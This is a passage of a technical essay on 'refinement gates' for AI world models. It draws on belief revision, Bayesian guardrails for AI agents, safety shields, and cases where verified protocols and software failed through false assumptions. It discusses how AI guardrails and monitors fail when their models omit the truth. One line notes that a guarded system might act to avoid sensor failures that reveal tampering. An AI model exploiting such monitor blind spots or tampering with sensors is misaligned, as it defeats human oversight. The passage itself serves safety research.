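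Logicians and computer scientists have studied how to absorb conflicting information since the 1980s, in a field called belief revision. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) introduced the dominant framework, known as AGM after their initials. AGM represents beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes all its logical consequences. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

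A formula called the Levi identity builds revision from the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, one first gives up the belief that p is false. The inclusion form of the gate allows expansion but forbids contraction, so it blocks revision at this first step. AGM revision also satisfies the postulates of success and consistency. Success requires that K ∗ p contain p, and consistency requires that K ∗ p be consistent whenever p is. When p conflicts with K, expanding K would satisfy success but produce a contradiction, while leaving K unchanged would preserve consistency but violate success.

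The same theory can be stated in terms of possible worlds, which is closer to how a world model works. A belief set corresponds to the set of worlds in which all its sentences are true. If new information is compatible with the old beliefs, revision refines the set by keeping only the old worlds in which the information is true. If it is incompatible, the result has to come from outside the old set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so an inclusion gate always blocks the revision.

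The braking correction most resembles a contraction. The engineers give up the claim that no stop is as weak as 4 m/s², but they still allow all the stronger stops. In the possible-worlds version, contraction widens the set of worlds by keeping the old ones and adding some in which the abandoned claim is false.

The theory leaves open how many worlds to add. At one extreme, maxichoice contraction adds a single world. This might be one where the brakes decelerate at exactly 4 m/s², with 5 m/s² still treated as impossible. At the other extreme, full meet contraction adds every world in which the claim is false, including those in which the brakes do nothing, so no braking point would be safe. Neither is realistic, and most of the theory concerns orderings that pick something in between. Such an ordering can make the change systematic, but AGM is about consistency rather than truth, so engineers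 still need tests to find out how weak the brakes can be.

AGM also assumes that new information is always accepted, which many theorists reject. A reading of 4 m/s², for example, might come from a broken sensor. David Makinson's screened revision (1997) protects a core of beliefs. If new information contradicts the core, nothing changes. Otherwise, the operation revises only beliefs outside the core. The theorem form of the gate is much like screened revision with the listed theorems as the core.

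Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, proved that screening inputs against a core of sentences is equivalent to fixing a set of credible worlds and accepting only inputs that are true in at least one of them. A gate with a fixed list of theorems therefore has a fixed boundary. The model can grow and shrink inside that boundary, but the gate never accepts a witness outside it. The inclusion form redraws the boundary around each accepted model and never widens it.

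Hansson and colleagues also define relative success, which holds when an operation either accepts the input or leaves the beliefs exactly as they were. A gate behaves this way if nobody keeps the rejected evidence. Repetition then doesn't help, because the hundredth weak stop is tested against the same model as the first. Other operations let evidence accumulate while the stated beliefs stay the same. For example, the operation that Konieczny and Pérez call improvement makes a sentence more plausible without yet accepting it, so that later evidence for it can succeed.

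Belief revision theory also distinguishes learning that a belief was wrong from learning that the world has changed. If the brakes were always weak on wet floors, the old theorem was never true. If they have worn down since January, it may have been true when somebody proved it. If the statements are dated, the model can include both braking of at least 6 m/s² in January and braking of at least 4 m/s² in June. If the theorem instead covers all times, it conflicts with the later measurement, and a gate that protects it blocks a report of worn brakes as well as the correction of an old mistake.

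### A prior probability of zero

Something very similar happens in Bayesian reasoning, which gives each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it on the evidence. For a hypothesis H with a prior of zero and evidence E with a probability above zero, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)
= P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0

No amount of evidence changes this result. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a prior of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

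Evidence can raise a tiny prior probability, but not a prior of zero. Suppose H is the hypothesis that the brakes are weak on wet floors, with initial odds of one to a million, and each test result is ten times as likely if H is true than if it is false. After six such results the odds are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one in favour. If the initial odds are zero, they stay at zero however many results come in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states that very surprising evidence raises confidence in a hypothesis significantly "unless it is zero to begin with".

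Leaving a behaviour out of a world model has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If every hypothesis under consideration rules out what has just happened, then P(E) is also zero, and applying Bayes' theorem would mean dividing by zero. This is the probabilistic counterpart of the contradictory axioms, except that the calculation stops, while a proof checker would go on to certify everything. Extended rules such as Kolmogorov conditionalization can update on some events of probability zero and so undo certainties, but a designer has to choose such a rule in advance.

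### Would a distribution over world models help?

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a single world model, a set of models, or a probability distribution over them. A designer could assign probabilities to many models and update them on the evidence, which seems to avoid the problem. A model whose probability has dropped to one in a million can still recover, unlike a behaviour that has disappeared from a model behind an inclusion gate.

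In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out what a guardrail could guarantee if it held a set of theories about the world and updated their probabilities as data arrived. The guardrail blocks an action if a cautious but still plausible theory gives it too high a chance of harm. If one of the theories is correct, the highest estimate of harm among them is at least as high as the correct estimate, even if nobody knows which theory is correct. This reasoning fails if the set doesn't include the correct theory.

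To bound the chance of harm for data that may change over time, they rank the theories by current probability and call a theory credible if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ × P(true theory), where P is the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate from any credible theory.

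The bound assumes that the true theory is in the set and has a prior above zero. The set must also be countable, meaning one could number the theories 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the truth has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the designer accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, α must be below 1 in 20,000. As the prior shrinks, α must shrink too, so increasingly far-fetched theories count as credible. If the prior is zero, no positive α meets the condition, so there is no bound.

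Bengio and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, and the episode ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. One of 1,024 possible hidden patterns determines the average rewards, and the agent initially treats them all as equally likely. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were few but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. The simulation shows how much reward a cautious guardrail can sacrifice, but it doesn't show what happens when the agent's hypotheses leave out the true pattern, because the true pattern was always among the 1,024.

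For the simpler case of independent observations from an unchanging source, the paper does describe what happens when the true theory is not among the candidates. The probability concentrates on the theories with the lowest relative entropy to the truth, which are roughly those that predict the data least badly. These theories can still underestimate the risk. Suppose 2% of stops end in harm, and the only candidate theories put the figure at 1% and 10%. The 1% theory has the lower relative entropy (about 0.004, against 0.051), so with enough data it receives nearly all the probability. The guardrail then estimates the risk at about half its true value, and more data tends to strengthen that estimate instead of correcting it.

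An unsigned commentary, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, objects that checking whether the set contains the true theory is as hard as the original safety problem. This seems right for a system that acts in an open-ended world. The result about relative entropy does provide some fallback when the true theory is missing, which the commentary denies. But that result only describes where the probability ends up, and the 1% example shows that it doesn't restore the bound on harm. Bengio and colleagues list how to work with partial explanations as an open problem. Using such explanations might remove the need for a single theory that is correct about everything.

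A designer can reduce the danger by adding a catch-all theory that gives some probability to every braking strength from 0 to 12 m/s². If the only other theory rules out stops below 6 m/s², a single trustworthy record of a stop at 4 m/s² moves all the probability to the catch-all. The guardrail then has to allow for very weak brakes, which makes it too cautious instead of too confident. But the catch-all covers only what its variables can describe, so a theory about braking strength cannot represent a forklift.

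Evidence can also fail to separate two theories that both have positive priors. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts whether harm occurs and another that predicts whether the system records harm. While the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value. If, for example, a vehicle's collision sensor then fails to record a real collision, the data favour the theory about the recording. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the credible set until the first such failure, so a system that counts tampering with the sensor as harm could try to avoid that failure.

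A distribution therefore improves on a single model by letting evidence correct mistakes among the listed theories, but it does not by itself add a theory that nobody thought of. If a refinement gate also applies to the list, engineers who discover the forklift problem cannot add a theory about forklifts, because that would count as widening the list.

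## Have proved safety properties rested on false assumptions?

Valid proofs of safety have rested on false assumptions in systems that many people relied on. The clearest cases come from security protocols and verified software, where the policy is a protocol or program and the world model describes the network, the other users and the machine that the program runs on. None of these systems had a refinement gate, so they are not evidence that a gate has ever kept an error in place. Any claim here about what a gate would have done is an inference from the rules of its two forms.

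### A dishonest user

The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, published in 1978, lets two users of a network confirm each other's identity. Each user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to them, and a secret key, which only they can use to decrypt it. If Bob completes a run that appears to be with Alice, he should really be talking to Alice. Leaving out the steps that fetch the public keys, the protocol has three messages:

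1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob returns Alice's number along with a random number of his own, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Alice can decrypt the second message, so Bob concludes that whoever returned his number must be Alice.

In the late 1980s, researchers analysed the protocol using a logic of what honest participants can conclude from each message. They allowed for hostile outsiders but said they had not tried to cover dishonest participants. In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (1995), Lowe treated the attacker as an ordinary network user with whom others might start a session.

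Suppose Alice starts a session with Ivan, who is dishonest. Ivan decrypts her number, re-encrypts it with Bob's key and sends it to Bob under Alice's name. He can't read Bob's reply, but he can forward it to Alice, who takes it for Ivan's reply. She decrypts it and returns Bob's number, encrypted with Ivan's key. Ivan passes the number on to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Ivan can ask it in Alice's name to transfer £1,000 to his account.

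In the repaired protocol, Bob adds his own name to the second message, so when Ivan forwards it, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Ivan's and stops. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe showed that this protocol is secure for a small system, and then proved that security for the small system implies security for a system of any size.

Lowe found the attack with FDR, a refinement checker. Refinement helped expose the error because Lowe compared the protocol with a specification in a model that included a dishonest user. A refinement gate would instead have compared that model with the earlier one. Adding a dishonest user widens the model, since that user may behave honestly but may also do other things, so the inclusion form of the gate would have rejected the change.

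The theorem form would also have rejected it if the list included the claim that the original three messages authenticate Alice. If the list included only the claim that the protocol in use authenticates her, Lowe could have submitted the wider model, the repaired protocol and the new proof together.

The wider model also assumes that the attacker can't guess the random numbers and that everyone starts with the right public keys. Denning and Sacco had already pointed out that the full protocol doesn't guarantee the right public keys, because an attacker could replay an old one whose matching secret key had leaked.

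### A key installed twice

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a network, the laptop and router exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers published proof sketches for the handshake in 2005, and for the next twelve years the main known attack was guessing the password.

In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed how to break WPA2's protection without the password. WPA2 encrypts each packet using the key and a counter value called a nonce, and it is secure only if no nonce repeats under the same key. When the laptop receives the third handshake message, it installs the key, sets the nonce to 0 and confirms with the fourth message. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the router sends the third again, and the laptop reinstalls the same key and resets the nonce to 0.

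An attacker between the two devices can cause this by blocking the fourth message. The laptop then encrypts new data with nonces it has already used, which lets the attacker decrypt and replay packets. With one of WPA2's three encryption methods, the attacker can also forge packets in both directions.

The attacker doesn't need to learn the key, so the attack doesn't contradict the proof that the handshake keeps the key secret. Vanhoef (2017), in a talk also called *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explained that researchers had proved this and, separately, that the encryption is secure, but nobody had proved that the two are secure when combined. The encryption proof relied on the false assumption that nothing outside the encryption, including the handshake, would cause a nonce to repeat.

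*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the several attempts it took to fix this. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures with only informal arguments that they would work, and IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that defeated both. One used a power-saving feature that seems unrelated to security. IEEE then drafted further countermeasures.

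Cremers and colleagues built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks, and proved that certain countermeasures prevent them. Any model in which the key can be installed a second time allows behaviours that the earlier model did not, so the inclusion form of the gate would reject it. Engineers who updated their model after each discovery would have had to widen it in 2017 and again in 2018, so a single exemption from the gate would not have been enough.

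Under the theorem form, the claim that outsiders can't read the traffic would block the correction if it referred to the unpatched handshake, because it is false of that handshake. The claim that the key stays secret is probably true of the unpatched handshake, but it fails in the model because Cremers and colleagues deliberately assumed the worst case, in which an attacker who sees one repeated nonce immediately obtains the whole key. This assumption makes their proof of the patched protocol stronger, but it also means that a gate that listed key secrecy for the unpatched handshake would reject the model.

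Their model also has limits, which they list. For example, it assumes that messages leave a queue in the order they entered it, and that a connection never runs a four-way handshake at the same time as the shorter handshake that distributes keys for broadcast traffic. If a real device violated either assumption, someone would have to widen the model again.

### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

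Protocol proofs are often about designs on paper, but Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined running code with machine-checked proofs. They studied three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers. They reviewed the source code and documentation, wrote test cases, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They also used a fuzzer, which disturbs a program's inputs or surroundings, to duplicate network packets or make disk operations fail. They searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, and the work took more than eight months.

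| Where the bug was | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer (code that connects the verified program to the network and disk) | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

All eleven shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions in the verified code about its surroundings. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old, so that a client saw the reply to a request but not the request itself. Verdi assumed that the disk writes each log entry completely or not at all. If a crash left a partial entry, the server crashed again every time it tried to recover.

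Verified code did fail, despite the zero in the table. One function in Verdi, generated from verified code, calls itself once for each log entry that another server has missed. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use.

Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds whenever the network has the properties they had stated. Their suggested fixes included abandoning UDP, which would make the old assumption true, and modelling the reordering of packets, which would change the assumption. A gate would allow the first fix, because the world model stays the same and the old proof applies again. The inclusion form of the gate would reject the second. For the vehicle with weak brakes, the equivalent of abandoning UDP would be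 to keep it off wet floors. That is a sound fix if somebody can enforce it, but a gate gives engineers a reason to prefer it even when they can't enforce it.

The other five bugs are not errors in a world model. IronFleet's specification, for example, didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this guarantee by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the gap and didn't regard it as a bug. Another bug made IronFleet's build tool report that a program had passed whenever the underlying prover crashed, even if the program asserted something false.

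Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the proof assistant Lean that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. A refinement gate would depend on the same kind of tool, so a similar bug could let it accept a false proof of refinement.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems are much larger and were studied differently. Three prototypes are also a small sample, but the results suggest that the proofs worked for what they covered and that the engineers' assumptions about the systems' surroundings were less reliable.

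### Failures in 2025 and 2026

A recent case follows the same pattern, though AI agents did most of the work of both building the software and attacking it. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, April 2026) describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. In about 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

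It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then tries to read up to n bytes into a 23-byte space. A 156-byte archive file could trigger this by declaring an enormous size, because lean-zip's unverified archive reader passed the size on without checking it.

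The false assumption was that the runtime works correctly for every size. A patch was pending when the post appeared and, like abandoning UDP, it would make the assumption true without changing the model. If the bug had to stay, engineers would need to widen the model to include the overflow, and the inclusion form would reject that change. The theorem form could probably accept it, since data under a gigabyte is far too small to make the sum wrap around. By June, Lean (2026) presented a version of the theorem without the one-gigabyte limit, for data no larger than an output limit that the caller sets.

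Verified code can have vulnerabilities too. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. Similarly, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, by libcrux's developer Cryspen, reports that bugs have repeatedly appeared in unverified components while large verified ones stayed free of them. But the other four vulnerabilities in *Verification Theatre* were in the verified specifications and proofs.

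One of the four was a wrong specification of multiplication, which undermined proofs that took the behaviour of certain processor instructions as axioms. This is close to a false world model, with the processor as the world. Multiplication has one result for each pair of inputs, so correcting the specification removes the wrong results and adds the right ones. Neither model refines the other, so the inclusion form rejects the correction.

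The costliest recent failure is a weaker example. On 3 November 2025, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as programs on blockchains. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) traces the theft to one rounding step. When a trader requested an amount of a token, the program rounded that amount down and so charged slightly too little. The developers had written in a code comment that the effect should be minimal, and it usually was. But the attackers first drained a pool until it held so little that the rounding error was large enough to exploit.

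Certora had verified parts of the same system in 2022. It had proved, for instance, that nobody could create new shares in a pool without adding assets to it, but nobody had proved that swapping one token for another and back never makes a profit. The main gap was therefore in the specification, although Certora adds that simplifying the arithmetic for the proofs can hide small rounding errors. Certora doesn't report that the attack broke any of the 2022 results, so a theorem gate that protected those results would probably have accepted a model with exact rounding, but it would not have prevented the theft.

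### Which guarantees could survive the correction?

Once the assumptions are corrected, a guarantee may need only a new proof, it may need a new controller, or it may be impossible for any controller to provide. Most of the guarantees above needed a new controller, which here means a changed protocol or program.

| Guarantee | What it needs under the corrected assumptions |
|---|---|
| Needham–Schroeder: Bob is really talking to Alice | A new controller: Bob adds his name to his reply |
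| WPA2: the key stays secret | Another proof |
| WPA2: outsiders can't read the traffic | A new controller: devices don't reset the nonce of a key in use |
| Chapar: clients never see a reply without its request | A new controller: servers discard duplicate packets and resend lost ones |
| lean-zip: decompression returns the original data | Probably just another proof |

A security proof usually covers one exact sequence of messages, so theorems compiled from existing proofs would be about the old protocols. A gate using that list of theorems would have blocked the corrected models for Needham–Schroeder, WPA2 traffic and Chapar, even though engineers could repair the design in each case.

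None of the five guarantees is clearly impossible for every controller, but preventing password guessing in WPA2 comes close. Someone who records a handshake can test password guesses offline for as long as they like, and Cremers and colleagues describe this weakness as inherent in the protocol's design. For devices that must follow WPA2, no patch can guarantee that a weak password stays secret. Its successor, WPA3, was designed to prevent offline guessing. Whether a property counts as false for every policy therefore depends on which policies the designer considers.

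These cases can't show how often verified systems fail, because people write about the ones that did. They also come from software, where researchers can repeat an attack at will and engineers can often repair the surroundings, both of which are harder with physical systems. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list three assumptions behind proofs about cars, drones and trains that break down in real autonomous systems. The proofs assume that the designer knows the positions of all relevant obstacles to within some error, knows what every vehicle or person might do in each situation, and has an accurate enough model of how those actions affect things like speed and distance.

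When a prediction fails, Fulton and colleagues want the system to work out why, build a corrected model and construct new control logic with a new proof. In exploratory experiments, they told a learning system only which actions it could take and let it discover what those actions did. The system learned far better limits on its actions than those based on the designers' initial assumptions. An inclusion gate would stop this process by rejecting any corrected model that allowed something the designers had ruled out.

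## Can a gate preserve less and still protect?

A refinement gate blocks corrections because it protects claims about brakes and floors as strictly as the rule against hitting people. A designer could instead preserve only the safety specification and rebuild the controller, withdraw only the guarantees that depended on a false assumption, or allow documented departures from the old model.

*Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) shows how strict a requirement refinement is for ordinary programs. It defines one program as more correct than another, relative to a specification, if it gives acceptable results for every input that the other handles acceptably. A program refines another exactly when it is more correct relative to every specification. In one example, a program takes a whole number s and must return a number from s² to s³. A program that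 returns s gives an acceptable result only for 0 and 1, while a program that returns s² always does. The second program is clearly better at the task, but it doesn't refine the first, because it returns 4 for input 2 and the first returns 2.

The inclusion form of the gate places the same requirement on world models. M′(π) ⊆ M(π) holds exactly when π meets, in M′, every specification that it meets in M, including M(π) itself. Most designers care about far fewer specifications.

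### Rebuilding the controller

Fulton and Platzer write the controller, the world and the specification as one formula:

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

If the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", "safe" remains true however many times the controller acts ("ctrl") and the physical world responds ("plant"). The equations in "plant" are usually the assumption about how the world behaves. Engineers derive the controller from those equations and the safety property, so they can derive another if the equations turn out to be wrong.

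A verification-preserving model update does this systematically. It takes a formula of this kind along with its proof, and returns a new formula along with a proof of that. The proof is a script that a theorem prover runs, so an update can edit the script at the same time as the model. One of the updates in Fulton and Platzer's library adds a disturbance term, meaning an unknown error in the equations of motion. Applied to the vehicle with weak brakes, it would work like this:

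1. The old equations say that the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 6 m/s². At speed v, the controller must start full braking while the obstacle is still at least v²/12 metres away.
2. The update adds an unknown loss of up to 2 m/s², so the brakes may deliver as little as 4 m/s².
3. It changes the controller's condition to match, so that braking must start at least v²/8 metres away.
4. It changes the proof to show that the remaining distance never drops below v²/8 during braking. The vehicle uses up v metres of that distance per second. If it slows at rate b, the distance it needs shrinks by v × b/4 metres per second, which is at least v because b is at least 4.

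With the old condition, step 4 would fail. The required distance, v²/12, shrinks by v × b/6 metres per second. When b is 4, that is only two thirds of v, so the vehicle's remaining distance would shrink faster than the required distance. At 12 m/s, the update moves the braking point from 12 m to 18 m.

An inclusion gate would reject this widening, and so would a theorem gate whose list named the old controller. The update passes because nobody has to prove anything about the old controller. Another update in the library also adds behaviours. It makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle and changes the controller to keep clear of the whole circle.

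A gate based on such updates would need more than their formal definition, which requires only that the new formula have a proof. Fulton and Platzer say in prose that an update preserves the original safety properties, but the definition would allow someone to replace "never hits an obstacle" with a statement that is always true. A designer would have to separately require that "safe" stay unchanged and check that "init" still describes states in which the system can really start. The new controller might also be useless, since a vehicle that never moves satisfies the specification about stationary obstacles.

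### Keeping several verified models

Engineers may not know which update is right, so Fulton and Platzer's learning algorithm uses a set of verified models, each with two monitors. The controller monitor checks whether an action is permitted in the current state, and the model monitor checks whether the model allows the latest change of state. In each cycle, the algorithm drops the models whose model monitor has failed and finds the actions that all the remaining controller monitors permit. An ordinary reinforcement learning method then chooses among those actions.

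Suppose three models predict that the vehicle's brakes always deliver exactly 8, 6 and 4 m/s² respectively. From 12 m/s the stopping distances are 9, 12 and 18 m, so at first the vehicle must brake 18 m from an obstacle. One stop at 6 m/s² contradicts the other two models, and the vehicle can then wait until 12 m. If the third model had instead predicted "at least 4 m/s²", that stop would not have contradicted it, and the vehicle would still have to brake at 18 m. The algorithm becomes less cautious only if its cautious models make predictions that observations can contradict. An active version speeds this up by favouring safe actions for which the models predict different results.

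Fulton and Platzer tested an error of this kind in a cruise-control simulation. The car's acceleration relative to the car in front was the commanded value multiplied by an unknown number, which was chosen at random for each episode and stayed fixed for up to 100 steps. They combined the disturbance update with one that fills in unknown parameters, and the system then identified the right number while driving. They designed the experiments for a set of models that contains the true one.

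The safety theorem makes the same assumption, which is the coverage condition limited to permitted actions. An accurate model must be in the set from the start, with a valid proof, and its equations must allow whatever really happens after any action its controller permits. Observations then never contradict this model, so the algorithm never drops it. Every action therefore has to pass the model's controller monitor, and the model's certificate shows that such actions are safe.

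If no model is accurate, the algorithm may eventually drop them all. The published listing allows an action only if it is safe under every model in the set. If the set is empty, every action vacuously meets this condition. For example, a stop at 5 m/s² would contradict all three braking models, and the filter would then permit the vehicle to accelerate towards an obstacle 1 m ahead. This is an inference from the listing, as Fulton and Platzer don't discuss the case. It doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes that the set contains an accurate model. An implementation should check for an empty set and switch to a default action, such as braking.

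### Shields that learn from measurements

A short list of models works badly for a quantity like braking strength, because the true value may lie between the entries. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one model with unknown quantities. Its system is a shield, a monitor that checks each action a learning agent proposes and substitutes a safe one when necessary.

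In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller commands and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield keeps a lower bound θ_min on θ and an upper bound φ_max on φ. If these bounds are true and the strongest braking command is B, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least Bθ_min − φ_max. Engineers prove once that the shield is safe for any true bounds. Measurements then tighten the bounds while the train runs, so the shield permits more actions.

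For the vehicle, suppose B is 8 m/s², θ is at least 0.75 and φ is at most 2 m/s². The vehicle can then rely on a deceleration of 8 × 0.75 − 2 = 4 m/s², which stops it from 12 m/s in 18 m. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.9 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 1.2 m/s², it can rely on 6 m/s² and stop in 12 m.

The shield tightens a bound only when it has evidence, which a refinement gate never requires. Since measurements are noisy, each new bound has some chance of being false, and the shield deducts that chance from a fixed safety budget, such as one in a million. Once the budget runs out, the shield can't use measurements to tighten the bounds further. To prevent cherry-picking, the part of the system that decides which measurements to combine has no access to their values, and no measurement counts in more than one control cycle. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these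 rules, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is no greater than the budget.

The proof requires a "compatible" environment, where the equations, the description of the noise and the initial bounds are all correct. If an initial bound is wrong, later measurements cannot loosen it, because the algorithm only tightens its bounds on constants. If the brakes wear out halfway through a run, the shield keeps relying on their earlier strength. So within a run, these bounds behave much like a model behind an inclusion gate, although evidence has to support each tightening. The shield can return to its original bounds when a new episode starts, but this helps with worn brakes only if those bounds were loose enough to allow for the reduced strength.

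Feng and colleagues tested shields in four simulated case studies, and no shielded agent crashed. Unshielded agents crashed an average of about 111 times while learning to drive a train over a hill, and 987 times while learning to avoid other aircraft. In both tasks, an adaptive shield reduced the average return less than a fixed one did. The average return in the hill task was 5.5 with a fixed shield, 7.0 with an adaptive one and 8.3 with none. In the aircraft task, it was 4.5 with a fixed shield, 6.6 with an adaptive one and 6.7 with none. But these environments met the shields' assumptions, so the experiments don't show what happens when an assumption is false.

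Most of the proof work happens before the system runs. Feng and colleagues' case studies required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed trivial help. An experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour.

Other shields re-estimate the model as a whole. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent learns outcome probabilities and periodically rebuilds the shield from its latest estimates. The first rebuild comes after 1,000 episodes and typically produces a very different shield. Until then, the shield's behavior depends heavily on how the method estimates what the agent hasn't yet learned, since an optimistic estimate treats almost all actions as safe from the beginning. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that adaptive models can support provable safety if their accuracy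 is formally guaranteed, but a world model with an omission error lacks that guarantee.

### When no controller can meet the specification

Rebuilding the controller fails if the corrected model makes the specification impossible to meet. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for this case. One of its examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The original model assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

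If a sensor reports both, the monitor detects the broken assumption and pauses the agent. A repair program then weakens the assumptions to allow what just happened and checks whether any controller can still meet the guarantees. If one can, the program builds a new shield. Otherwise, it weakens the guarantees until a controller can meet them. In the mine, one guarantee now requires the pump to be on and the other requires it to be off, so at least one must be weakened.

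The order is sensible because the repair widens the model before anyone changes the guarantees, whereas a refinement gate protects the model first. Georgescu and colleagues report near-optimal reward and perfect compliance in simulations of the mine pump and of the Atari game *Seaquest*. Still, choosing between a flood and an explosion means deciding which harm is worse, and the smallest change to the formulas may not be the safest. People should make that choice, preferably before the sensor reports both dangers. Pausing may also be unsafe, for example in a mine that is filling with water.

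### Withdrawing only what depended on the mistake

When evidence refutes one assumption out of hundreds, most certificates may not rely on it. Truth maintenance systems, which AI researchers have built since the 1970s, record the reasons for each conclusion. When a reason fails, the system withdraws the conclusion unless another recorded reason supports it, then applies the same check to any conclusions that relied on the withdrawn one.

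Suppose the safety case for the vehicle has three assumptions:

- C: the camera detects every obstacle at least 15 m ahead.
- R: the radar detects every obstacle at least 15 m ahead.
- B: the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 6 m/s².

The vehicle drives at 12 m/s and brakes fully as soon as either sensor detects something. To avoid an obstacle, it needs B and at least one of C and R. If fog refutes C, or the wet-floor tests refute B, these guarantees fare differently:

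| Guarantee | Smallest sufficient sets of assumptions | If C is false | If B is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stops within 12 m of starting to brake | {B} | Stands | Withdrawn |
| It starts to brake at least 15 m from an obstacle | {C} or {R} | Stands, because of R | Stands |
| It avoids the obstacle | {B, C} or {B, R} | Stands, because of B and R | Withdrawn |

Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, treat a model as a list of constraints that every step must satisfy. They call a subset of those constraints an inductive validity core for a property if it is enough to prove that property. A core is minimal if no smaller subset of it is enough. Adding constraints to a core can't spoil the proof, because a constraint only removes behaviours.

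A gate could use cores to demand less. Let M_S be the model that keeps only the constraints in a core S. M_S is usually much wider than the old model M, but the guarantee still holds in it. It therefore holds in every model that refines M_S, including models that don't refine M. Instead of comparing a new model with the whole old model, the gate could compare it with the core of each guarantee. If the fog correction changes only C, the new model still satisfies B and R, so it passes for all three guarantees in the table. (This gate is an inference from the definition. Ghassabani and colleagues don't propose one.)

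A simple way to find a minimal core is to delete each constraint in turn and retry the proof, restoring the constraint if the proof no longer works. After one pass, the remaining constraints form a minimal core, but which one depends on the order of deletion. For the guarantee that the vehicle avoids the obstacle, deleting C first leaves {B, R}, while deleting R first leaves {B, C}. Each deletion requires a new proof attempt, and some attempts may never finish. Ghassabani and colleagues' faster method starts from the proof the model checker has already found and picks out the constraints used in that proof. The result is sound, though not always minimal.

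A core can be much smaller than the set of components that feed data into a result. In one of Ghassabani and colleagues' examples, a function combines an input with the previous output, and the program then takes the absolute value and adds it to a running total. The total can never be negative, whatever the function does. The minimal core therefore leaves the function out, while a tool that followed the flow of data would list it as a dependency and withdraw the guarantee whenever somebody corrected the function.

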